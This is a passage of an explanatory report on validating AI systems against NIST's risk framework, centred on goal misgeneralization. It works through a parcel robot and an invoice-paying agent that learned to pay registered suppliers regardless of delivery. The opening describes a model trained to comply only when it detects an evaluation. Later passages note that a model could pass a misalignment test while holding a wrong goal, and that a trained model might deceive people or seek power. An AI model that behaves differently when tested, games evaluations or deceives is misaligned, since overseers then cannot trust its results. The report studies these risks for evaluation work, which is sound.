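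Santos-Grueiro's main theorem concerns a harder case, systems that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. To show that such systems are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt made the evaluation explicit and less consistently when it only implied one. The construction is artificial, and even under the theorem, behavioral tests can still reveal violations and show how a system behaves within the tested conditions.

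Finally, a requirement about results doesn't cover the reasons for them. In buildings with reception just inside the entrance, the robot meets the requirement despite its wrong goal, so it isn't true there that a system with a wrong goal fails its intended use. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a system's behavior in one setting can be consistent with several goals.

A goal that never causes a wrong result is harmless as long as the use stays the same. But a company could easily describe the use as "delivering parcels in office buildings" and see no reason to validate the robot again before sending it to a new building. It could instead require the robot to deliver to the desk, wherever the desk is. This is about as close as a requirement on results can come to a requirement on the goal, and showing that the robot meets it takes evidence from buildings with desks in different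 places.

### The Playbook's three forms of validity

The framework's definition doesn't specify what good evidence for validation looks like, but the Playbook gives some guidance. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook on testing, has an item numbered 2.5, which asks organizations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable and to document the limits of its generalizability. Among the suggested actions is to find ways of measuring three forms of validity:

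| Form | NIST's definition | What it would mean for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | "the test is measuring the concept it claims to measure" | Whether the company's count of deliveries really counts deliveries |
| Internal validity | "relationship being tested is not influenced by other factors or variables" | Whether the desk, or something that is always near it, explains where the robot stops |
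| External validity | "results are generalizable beyond the training condition" | Whether the score would hold in a different kind of building |

Item 2.5 also warns about proxies, which development teams often construct for things they cannot observe or measure directly. NIST's examples are fairness, hireability, honesty and the propensity to commit a crime. It advises teams to demonstrate construct validity, because without this and other kinds of validation they may overlook confounding variables (outside factors that could account for a test result) and spurious correlations (patterns in the data that don't reflect a real connection).

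Both terms fit the parcel robot's training buildings, where the desk and the entrance always went together. But NIST's warning is about proxies that people build into their measures, and nobody set up the entrance as a proxy. The robot came to rely on it during training.

### The evaluator's proxy and the learned proxy

An evaluator's proxy is something that people measure in place of what they care about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that choose patients for extra care in the US health system. The extra care is for the people with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict costs instead, because past costs are on record. Patients with poor access to care cost less than others who are just as ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and that Black and white patients with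 the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

Construct validity is the right tool for this problem because it leads an evaluator to ask whether costs reflect needs. A comparison with patients' health shows that they reflect needs poorly, so the remedy is to change the measure. The model had learned what its developers trained it to predict, so this was a misspecified objective rather than a wrong goal learned from a correct objective.

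A system can come to rely on a learned proxy even if the measure is perfectly good. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. An evaluator who compared the network's diagnoses with the correct ones would be measuring the right thing, but the score would be misleading because the ink would be missing if the network had to diagnose a lesion before a doctor did.

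The same thing can be both kinds of proxy. Suppose the parcel company records a delivery whenever a sensor inside the main entrance detects a parcel. The robot scores perfectly everywhere, including in the new building, where reception is on the third floor. A check of construct validity would show that the sensor doesn't measure whether parcels reach reception, and the company might require the receptionist's signature instead. With that measure, the robot fails as soon as it starts work in the new building. But in the old buildings it still collects a signature for every parcel, so a better measure alone doesn't reveal what it has learned.

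Internal validity is more relevant to the learned proxy because it concerns other possible explanations for a result. If the company wants to know whether the robot stops where it does because of the desk, the entrance is a confounding variable. The usual solution is to move the desk and leave everything else unchanged, and the Playbook does recommend principles of experimental design. However, NIST's definition applies to whatever relationship a team has decided to test. A trial of whether softer wheels reduce breakages could have high internal validity even if the robot left every parcel at the entrance. The team would test for the proxy only if someone thought the robot's success needed explaining.

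Even researchers trying to identify a system's goal can miss a confounding variable. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, apparently because it cared more about color than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks its images before the agent sees them, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

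They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others chose the gem. Most had kept their skill. The preferences probably differed because the agents receive red, green and blue as separate channels. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. An agent that had learned to use green would go for the green line.

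The original result was partly due to an arbitrary choice of channel, which nobody would have guessed by watching one agent. But that choice cannot fully explain the result, because in a version of the maze with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

### Equal scores and different behavior

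The 100 maze agents came from the same training procedure but went after different things. D'Amour and colleagues had described the general problem three years earlier. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over another, so which one it produces depends on details such as the random seed.

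Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. In the early weeks infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

and the case counts reveal only this difference. To take invented values, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But if people are infectious for ten days, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, compared with less than 5 percent if they are infectious for two. A forecaster who checked both versions against more data from the early weeks would find nothing wrong with either.

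D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training one system repeatedly with small changes, usually a new random seed. They compared the resulting models on an ordinary test and on a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness.

| Systems | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 copies of an image classifier (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
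| 30 copies of a larger image classifier (BiT) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 55.5% correct, standard deviation 0.8 points |
| 100 versions of the language model BERT | Pronoun task: 96.0 to 96.5% correct | Correlation of answers with the share of women in each profession: 0.26 to 0.51 |

In the pronoun task, BERT had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to. The stress test used sentences whose wording settled the question, so a model did not need stereotypes about who does which job. Some versions relied on them much more than others, and accuracy on the ordinary task poorly predicted which ones did. The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. These differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

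These results, now six years old, show that two models can pass the same validation and still behave differently in use. They are weaker evidence about goals. The image classifiers did badly on pixelated images whatever their seed, which looks like lost skill. The pronoun results come closer to showing a wrong goal, because the models kept their skill at the ordinary task and differed in how much they relied on a proxy.

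Underspecification also differs from the problem with the surgical ink. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photographs, so the ink would improve the score of any network trained on them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and expect every well-trained copy of the network to share it. When the cause is underspecification, the copies behave differently, so training several and comparing them can reveal the problem.

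This comparison is a useful check, but agreement between copies does not show that they have learned the right goal. In the original maze, agents trained with several seeds all preferred the yellow gem, and they may all have found the same proxy easiest to learn. Comparing only a few copies could also miss a rare exception. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. An organization that retrains its system should therefore validate the new copy, even if only the seed has changed.

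In clean data, models that are more accurate under familiar conditions tend to be more accurate under new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that this relationship can break down when the training labels contain errors and the data contain spurious features. The relationship held despite the errors when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the incorrect labels.

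*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes 45 language model training runs, using nine new seeds at each of five model sizes. Training went much the same way across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. This suggests that scale makes the outcome of training less arbitrary. But neither study tested how the models behave when an intended goal and a proxy conflict, and models that converge on the same predictions could also converge on the same mistake.

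### Measurement theory and the learned goal

A learned goal, like ideology or intelligence, cannot be observed directly, so the methods social scientists use to measure such things seem relevant. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend that AI evaluators borrow these methods. They separate the broad idea behind a word, such as "reasoning", from an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. They think machine-learning researchers often skip the definition, which makes it hard to know what a score means. They acknowledge the objection that current evaluations "kind of work", but reply that this is no longer good enough as generative AI spreads into more real-world settings.

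Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were typical of alignment benchmarks, which use disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

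Interest has grown since then. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests the validity of 56 benchmarks, including some for safety, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lays the groundwork for evaluations of agents. A joint research center of NIST and Carnegie Mellon University helped fund *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026).

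The most useful idea for wrong goals comes from Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion that somebody draws from a score, and write the general form as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the additional assumptions and I the inference. A score on held-back data supports a conclusion about the model's average error on more data of the same kind, provided that the test data are independent of the model, come as independent samples from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Anything more ambitious needs further assumptions, and evidence for them.

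For the parcel robot, the conclusion "it will deliver nearly every parcel in buildings like these" requires only those conditions. The conclusion "it is trying to reach the desk" also requires the assumption that no other goal would have produced the same results, which is false in the old buildings. So the test has good construct validity as a measure of delivery in familiar buildings, but poor construct validity as a measure of the learned goal. This is a strong reason to apply construct validity to goals as well as to measures of performance, since doing so would at least stop the company from claiming more than the test shows.

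Finding a test with better validity is harder. One standard check is convergent validity, which requires a new measure to agree with an established measure of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. For example, two tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend may agree because both treat arrests as a record of crimes. Similarly, two tests of the parcel robot in the old buildings would agree because the desk and the entrance are in the same place there. Discriminant validity requires measures of different things to give different results, but in those buildings a measure of the robot's goal and a measure of its skill would give identical scores. Both checks need cases in which the desk and the entrance are in different places.

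*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) validated its multiple-choice test of misalignment by giving the questions to GPT-5.2 under two instructions. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when asked which answer a misaligned AI would choose. Models that had become generally misaligned after training on narrow examples of harmful behavior also did much worse on the test. This is good evidence that the questions measure what the paper calls "obvious forms of misalignment".

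It also shows that GPT-5.2 could tell which answers the researchers would disapprove of. A model with the same knowledge and a wrong goal could avoid those answers whenever that served its goal, and would also score below 1 percent.

Predictive validity, meaning whether scores predict something outside the test, would provide stronger evidence. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which presents a benchmark covering 37 alignment-related behaviors, leaves this for future work and suggests comparing scores with incident reports and user complaints. Real use is likely to include situations no tester thought of, such as a desk on the third floor. But the comparison can begin only after systems have been in use long enough for people to notice and report failures.

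## What NIST's testing guidance asks for and what it would reveal

The parcel company's validation failed because nobody tested the robot in a building with reception upstairs. NIST's testing guidance might have prompted such a test. The guidance is partly in the Core, which divides each of the four functions into numbered outcomes called subcategories, and partly in the Playbook, which suggests actions for each outcome. Since 2025 NIST has added several drafts and a pilot study. Much of this newer material concerns software, so an office agent is a better example than a robot for following the guidance step by step.

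### An agent that pays invoices

A company trains an agent to handle its invoices. For each one, the agent gathers the purchase order, the invoice and the warehouse's receiving report, which records how many items arrived. It files the three documents together, then pays or refuses. The company wants to pay for goods that have arrived, and the reward matches that goal. The agent earns one point for paying on time for delivered goods or refusing to pay for undelivered ones, and nothing otherwise.

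The training data are 10,000 past invoices. Suppliers on the company's register sent 9,000 of them and had delivered the goods for every one. Unregistered senders, mostly fraudsters, sent the other 1,000 and delivered nothing. The agent learns to pay only registered suppliers, which earns all 10,000 points. Paying only for delivered goods would earn the same score.

Some months after the agent goes into service, a strike closes a port. The company receives 1,000 invoices that month, 900 of them from registered suppliers, but the goods for 300 of those 900 never arrive. For these orders, the warehouse issues receiving reports with a quantity of zero. The agent collects the reports, files them in the right place, and pays all 900 invoices. The failure comes from a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill, because the agent can clearly read the reports well enough to match them to the right orders,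 and a little training on undelivered goods would probably teach it to withhold payment.

### Purposes, requirements and data

Map 1.1 covers a system's intended purposes, the settings in which it will run, and the assumptions people make about both. The company's record might read "pay suppliers promptly for goods received". This record can't reveal a wrong goal, because the agent doesn't exist yet. But if the company also wrote down its assumption that registered suppliers deliver, anyone who read the record later would have the idea of testing a case where one doesn't.

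Under Map 1.6, organizations gather requirements from the relevant people, and the requirements they end up with depend on whom they ask. The accounts department might want complete files and payment to registered suppliers within 30 days. The agent meets those requirements both before and during the strike. If the warehouse staff add that the company should pay only for goods it has received, the 300 payments count as errors.

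Map 2.3 concerns the design of experiments and whether the data are representative and suitable. The most useful evidence here would be a simple count of the training invoices:

| | Goods arrived | Goods did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Registered supplier | 9,000 | 0 |
| Unregistered sender | 0 | 1,000 |

The two zeros mean that the data cannot distinguish an agent that responds to deliveries from one that responds to the register. The company can find this out before training, so Map 2.3 offers the earliest chance to catch the problem.

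But this chance is easy to miss. The data are representative of the company's past, because its registered suppliers did deliver, and nobody has a particular reason to compare these two columns. If each invoice record has 40 fields, there are 780 pairs of fields. A program could check them all, but it would also flag many pairs that go together for harmless reasons, such as a supplier's name and its bank account.

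### Tests before release

Measure 2.3 calls for evidence that the system performs well in conditions similar to deployment. The company holds back 2,000 recent invoices and runs the agent on them in a copy of its payment system, and the agent handles every one correctly. This test reveals less the more closely it resembles ordinary business, because registered suppliers normally deliver. The result would be different only if the company happened to hold back invoices from a month when a strike stopped deliveries.

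Under Measure 2.5, the item on validity and reliability, the company also has to document how far its results generalize beyond the conditions in which it developed the agent. To do this honestly, it would have to write that all the evidence concerns registered suppliers who delivered and unregistered senders who didn't. A reader could then see that nobody knows how the agent treats a registered supplier who fails to deliver. The reader still couldn't tell what the agent has learned. If the company wrote only "Tested on invoices from the past two years", that would also be true, but the reader couldn't see the gap in the evidence.

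For Measure 2.5, the Playbook suggests exploring a system's limitations by testing scenarios that differ from its operating environment. Of the steps before release, this is the most likely to expose the agent's wrong goal. Testers could write 50 invoices from registered suppliers and attach receiving reports with a quantity of zero. The agent would pay all 50, and its complete files and on-time payments would also show testers that it had kept its skill. Such a test meets all three conditions for detecting a wrong goal.

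The suggestion also means a company can't exclude missed deliveries from testing by describing the agent's work differently. If missed deliveries are a normal part of that work, Measure 2.3 already covers them. If the company insists that they aren't, they are a scenario that differs from the operating environment, which the suggestion covers. The company can still fail to think of them.

Testers are quite likely to miss the scenario that reveals the problem, because scenarios can differ in so many ways. They might try invoices in Polish, blurred scans or ten times the usual volume, and the agent might handle them all. People who know the work would help, since an accountant would probably think of a missing delivery early on. A more mechanical method is to change one field at a time in an ordinary invoice and ask whether the change ought to affect the payment. With 40 fields and 20 copies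 of each altered invoice, this takes 800 simulated payments, and testers don't have to suspect the register beforehand. The method would miss behavior that appears only when two fields change together.

Measure 2.6 is about safety, including whether a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The agent does well on this, since it calls a clerk when it can't read a document and stops when the bank's server is down. But an invoice from a registered supplier is familiar to the agent, so nothing would trigger a safe failure. The safety evaluation also covers the risks that the organization identified under Map, so it would include payments for missing goods only if somebody had listed them.

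For Measure 2.13, the company evaluates its own tests and metrics. It could do this well by building a decoy, a few lines of code that pay every registered supplier and never open a receiving report. The decoy would score 100 percent on the 2,000 held-back invoices, which would prove that those invoices cannot expose an agent that does the same. NIST doesn't prescribe decoys, and the company would still have to think of the right one. A review that only checked whether the metrics were consistent and easy to calculate would find nothing wrong.

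### Documenting what goes unmeasured

Under Measure 1.1, organizations choose metrics for their most significant risks first. Unusually, they must also properly document the risks and trustworthiness characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that they justify each omission and record the metrics they considered but did not use.

A good entry for the invoice agent would be: "We have not established whether the agent responds to deliveries or to the register, because the two always agree in our data." Whoever approved the release would then know that the 100 percent score had left this question open. The company would also have to justify not running the test, which would be hard because 50 altered invoices would be enough to find out. For a language model that can recognize when someone is testing it, "cannot" might be a fair answer.

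The Playbook's version of this duty covers only the risks and trustworthiness characteristics that the organization identified under Map, so a company that never considered that its agent might pursue the wrong goal has no such risk to record. The subcategory's own sentence on documentation doesn't have this limit. It applies to any trustworthiness characteristic that goes unmeasured, including "valid and reliable", so a careful company would have some reason to ask which part of the agent's validity it had not measured.

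Measure 3.2 extends the same idea to risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques. Organizations should consider ways to track them. The head of accounts might review the entry every three months. Somebody would then understand what the strike implied when it happened, although the reviews would not expose the agent beforehand.

Under *Manage*, the part of NIST's Playbook on responding to risks, a company that sold the agent to others would also have to document the remaining risks and tell buyers about known limitations. A buyer whose suppliers often fail to deliver would badly need this information.

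### Once the deliveries stop

Under Measure 2.4, the company monitors the agent's functionality and behavior in use. Its monthly figures might look like this:

| | Before the strike | During the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Files with all three documents | 99% | 99% |
| Payments made by the due date | 99% | 99% |
| Unregistered senders refused | 100% | 100% |
| Payments that were for goods received | 100% | 67% |

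The wrong goal affects only the last row, and the company may well lack that row. To produce it, somebody would have to compare the payments with the warehouse's records, which is much of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

Monitoring the inputs would help more here than it did with the parcel robots. The share of registered suppliers' receiving reports with a quantity of zero rises from none to a third, which should set off an alarm. If the agent goes on paying as before when a third of the reports change from full to empty, it can't be using the quantities in them. In its discussion of Manage 2.2, NIST describes drift as a change in a system's performance and trustworthiness that can make the system less valuable, but here the agent's behavior should have changed and didn't.

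NIST's suggested controls for Manage 2.2 include business rules that restrict a system's outputs. A rule that blocked payment whenever the receiving report showed zero would have prevented 300 payments. The log of blocked payments would also have shown that the agent kept trying to make them. Such a rule is the cheapest remedy available, and it works even if nobody understands why the agent behaves as it does.

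Under Measure 4.2, domain experts and other relevant people confirm that the system is performing consistently as intended. The accounts department would report that the files are complete, and the suppliers who were paid without delivering anything are unlikely to complain. An auditor or the warehouse manager would object on opening almost any of the 300 files, because each contains a receiving report showing zero, and comparing that report with the order and the invoice is a routine accounting check. For Measure 1.3, NIST recommends assessors who did not build the system, and measures that look beyond averages to costly "pockets of failures". Both would make it more likely that somebody opened the right file, though only after the company had lost the money.

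Under Manage 1.1, the organization determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose and stated objectives, and whether to go ahead with it. Before release, the company would say yes because of the perfect score. During the strike, it would say no if it had the data in the last row of the table or had heard from the warehouse.

The closest the steps come to addressing the agent's goal is a Playbook question for Manage 1.1 about how the technical specifications align with "the AI system's goals and objectives". NIST almost certainly means the company's goals, because another question in the same list concerns the goals the organization expects to achieve by designing or deploying the system. On its own, though, the phrase could refer to what the agent has learned to pursue.

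Manage 2.4 requires mechanisms for overriding or shutting down a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for using them. The word "outcomes" is useful because the agent's performance on the first three rows is steady, but paying for missing goods is the wrong outcome. However, a threshold based on late payments would never trigger a shutdown.

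The Playbook's reading lists come closer to addressing the problem than its suggested actions do. For Manage 2.2, NIST lists D'Amour and colleagues' study of underspecification. For Measure 1.1, it lists *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues tested, among other things, whether models say they want to acquire resources. Someone who read these references would learn that a system's goals may need investigating. NIST plans to update the Playbook once it has revised the framework, which would be a good opportunity to add suggested actions based on these references.

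### The outline and the benchmark draft

In its July 2025 outline for a standard on TEVV, NIST proposes a general framework to help evaluators choose their methods. The outline leaves out detailed instructions because the field is changing too quickly. NIST intends to submit the eventual draft to the US committee that contributes to ISO/IEC's work on AI. The project page (NIST, 2025), last updated on July 30, 2026, still invites suggestions for the draft.

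In the outline, NIST acknowledges several limits of testing. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally infeasible for large models. Many results are probabilities, and they hold only for a time because a system's surroundings change. Evaluators cannot always make an objective testable, and TEVV may never fully cover some disputed objectives, such as ethical behavior. Evaluators probably cannot establish certain characteristics of systems based on large language models with complete certainty. A system's learned goal would fit into this discussion, but NIST doesn't mention it. Throughout the outline, the objectives are those of the people who build, buy or evaluate the system.

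NIST observes that a model's developer usually doesn't know how customers will use it, while customers lack the developer's technical insight. Suppose the company had bought the invoice agent from a developer. The developer would know that every registered supplier in the training data had delivered, and the company would know that its port sometimes closes. They could work out the danger only by sharing what they knew.

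NIST also warns that simplifying a concept can make a test more reliable but less valid. For example, "Pay what we owe" is hard to score. If the test used "Pay registered suppliers within 30 days" instead, any two evaluators would agree on the result, but the agent with the wrong goal would get full marks.

It would also help if evaluators documented, as NIST proposes, what they could and could not measure and how far changes in the environment might affect their results. For the invoice agent, they should then write something like "these results apply while registered suppliers deliver". This goes a little further than Measure 1.1, because evaluators would have to name the change that would make their results unsafe to rely on.

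In January 2026, NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. It also says that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The draft's glossary defines robustness much as the framework does.

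The agent would score 98 percent on a benchmark of 500 invoices, ten of them for goods that never arrived. The draft recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for each item as well as the total, which would show that all ten failures were of the same kind. It also describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice. A transcript would show the agent opening a report with a zero on it and then paying. The Princeton researchers found transcripts valuable in a similar setting, the simulated customer service desk τ-bench. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations there for every model, which the final accuracy scores did not show.

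The draft also mentions that some high-stakes assessments focus on a system's worst-case behavior. This focus would suit the invoice agent if the benchmark included the agent's worst case, an undelivered order from a registered supplier.

Other recent NIST work improves evaluation but would not affect this problem. NIST AI 800-3, also from 2026, applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, but a more exact margin of error around 98 percent would not explain the other 2 percent. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a PYMNTS article, describes AITE, a program that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance. This prevents memorization, but secret invoices from ordinary months would be no harder for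 the agent than public ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the newest draft for comment on November 24. That draft concerns uplift, the extent to which AI improves what people can do.

### How ARIA scores robustness in context

NIST's program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) observes what happens when people use AI applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe its pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning travel. NIST evaluated the applications through model testing with fixed prompts, red teaming by people who tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testing by people with ordinary requests.

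In its glossary, NIST (2025) defines "contextual robustness" by repeating the framework's definition of robustness and specifying that the circumstances include real-world contexts and users' expectations. The addition matters because users' expectations are a guide to what the system is for, as when the company expects to receive goods for its money.

The measuring instrument is the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Trained annotators label the conversations, and the human testers fill in questionnaires. NIST converts every answer to a risk score between 0 and 10, where 10 is worst, and combines the scores in a tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which scored only the risk to validity and reliability. At most levels of the tree, NIST takes an average or a median, but the overall score is the highest of the three testing methods' scores. The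 meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its overall score was 6.30.

The index reports the highest level of risk found in any kind of test, whereas the robustness gap subtracts one result from another. An application that was equally bad everywhere would therefore score badly on the index, though it would pass the framework's definition of robustness taken literally. Reporting the highest score also prevents two good results from hiding a bad one.

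Combining scores within each kind of test can still hide a serious fault, though. Suppose that in a field test the annotators score the invoice agent on five items. It gets 0 on four of them and 10 on the fifth, for breaking the rule against paying for missing goods, so the average is 2.0. The users also answer five questions, and their answers score 0 on four and 10 on the one about broken rules. The pilot took the median of the users' scores in field tests, which here is 0. Combining the annotators' 2.0 and the users' 0 gives a field-test score of 1.0, below the 2.88 that Greenberg and colleagues considered low for the travel planner.

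Anyone who looked further down the tree would find the two 10s, and Greenberg and colleagues present this transparency as an advantage of the method. NIST also intends to explore giving some items more weight than others. But a manager who saw only the overall score would be reassured.

Whether the 10s appeared at all would depend on the test cases, and some of the pilot's cases were good. In model testing, the meal planner had to explain how to make hamburgers and hot dogs, first for anyone and then for a patient with celiac disease. A planner that had learned to give the most popular recipe would do well on the first request and fail the second. The travel planner's prompts asked how its advice would change for a friend in a wheelchair. By varying what users need, the testers created situations in which a popular answer and a helpful one differ, though they did not set out to find wrong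 goals.

Red teaming would probably expose the invoice agent's flaw fastest. Someone trying to take the company's money would soon think of posing as a registered supplier and sending an invoice without delivering anything. In the pilot, red teamers rated how much effort it took to make an application break its rules. They would rate this agent "very low effort", since an ordinary invoice is enough.

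ARIA is a research program, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* explicitly states that it is not a test for oversight or certification. Formal validation of the index is still future work. The conversations were also hard to judge. In the uncalibrated annotations, there were 741 cases where annotators considered whether an application had broken a rule, and in 111 of them they could not tell. The invoice agent would be easier to judge because the warehouse records are clear. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organizations that want to run evaluations of this kind.

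The pilot defines validity as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. It therefore measures the output, not the goal that would explain it.

### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that was open for comment from August 7 to October 6. The draft describes a method for designing an evaluation to suit a particular organization. It covers systems ranging from statistical models to agents. The organization tests its system with a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

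*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". In the first stage, the invoice company would state what it wants to find out. In the second, it would decide what to measure and build the tests, which might include a simulated month of invoices and an audit of 100 files. It would run the tests in the third stage and interpret the results in the fourth.

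The result depends heavily on the first two stages. If the company began by asking "Does the agent process invoices quickly and completely?", the later stages would show that it does. If it began by asking "Do we pay only for what we receive?", the second stage would include a comparison with the warehouse's records, and the audit would reveal the problem as soon as the sample included an undelivered order.

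Marks, a risk consultant, notes that the draft warns about Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. NIST is concerned that developers may optimize a system for a benchmark without improving it in real use. That problem is closer to a misspecified objective than to a wrongly learned goal. The invoice company trained its agent on exactly what it wanted, so the warning would not have led it to suspect anything. Marks also reports NIST's advice to combine several kinds of evaluation and to test in real conditions, which would have been more useful to the company.

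In its summary of the draft, NIST describes TEVV as a source of evidence that systems can meet "individual or organizational goals", which are again people's goals. The method is flexible enough for an organization to choose the agent's learned goal as one of the concepts to measure, most naturally in the first stage. But the company would have to think of this itself. One question Marks recommends asking about any evaluation is "What didn't we test?" This might prompt the company to consider the learned goal, because an honest answer would include registered suppliers who fail to deliver.

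## Whether a wrong goal should count as a robustness failure

Suppose the invoice company does test an undelivered order from a registered supplier, and the agent pays it. The staff now have to enter the fault in the company's risk register. They could record it as "not robust", which would send it to the engineers who run the stress tests. They could give wrong goals a separate entry, because wrong goals need different repairs and may do more damage. Or they could decline to choose, because the payment alone doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or just can't make sense of a receiving report. Researchers have defended versions of all three positions.

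### The case for calling it a robustness failure

Langosco and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure, meaning that a system does well in conditions like those of its training and badly in others. Shah and colleagues call it "a specific form of robustness failure". Langosco's team originally used the name "objective robustness failure". They switched to the current term to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards and to keep the field from having two names for the same thing, but they still regarded it as a failure to generalize.

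The invoice agent's behavior also counts as a robustness failure under NIST's definition. Before the strike, all of its payments were for goods received, but during the strike only 67 percent were. The agent did not maintain its level of performance when circumstances changed, and the definition does not require incompetence to be the cause.

Wrong goals also share some causes with ordinary robustness failures. Langosco and colleagues attribute their coin and maze results partly to underspecification, the same problem that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers. Langosco and colleagues suggest that existing robustness research on relationships that hold across many training environments might help systems learn the right goal. The remedy that worked in CoinRun was more varied training, with the coin placed at random in a few levels.

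But more varied training can improve a system's abilities without teaching it the intended goal. CoinRun belongs to a suite of games whose designers generated the levels by computer to encourage robust generalization. That variety taught the agent to get through new levels but not to look for the coin. An organization that varies the wrong things could therefore turn a system that fails harmlessly in new settings into one that competently does the wrong thing there. An engineer who knew only that the invoice agent "isn't robust" might well add blurred scans and foreign-language invoices to its training. The agent would then process those invoices too, but it would still pay for missing goods.

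A model can also have a wrong goal when conditions have not changed. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for actions that serve some objective. They note that such a model might deceive people or seek power even in the conditions it was trained in. It might score the same in familiar and new conditions, leaving no robustness gap to measure.

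These are reasons to distrust the label as a guide to repairs, but they don't make it wrong. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to adversarial robustness failures, in which someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input to fool a model. Those are robustness failures by any reasonable definition, yet they have their own causes and tests. Goal misgeneralization could likewise be a robustness failure with its own causes and tests.

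### The case for a separate entry

A hospital distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, although both cause fevers, because antibiotics help with only one of them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a similar reason for separating wrong goals from lost skill. They consider a system that chooses its actions by planning, using two learned parts:

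- The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action.
- The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), estimates how good each state is.

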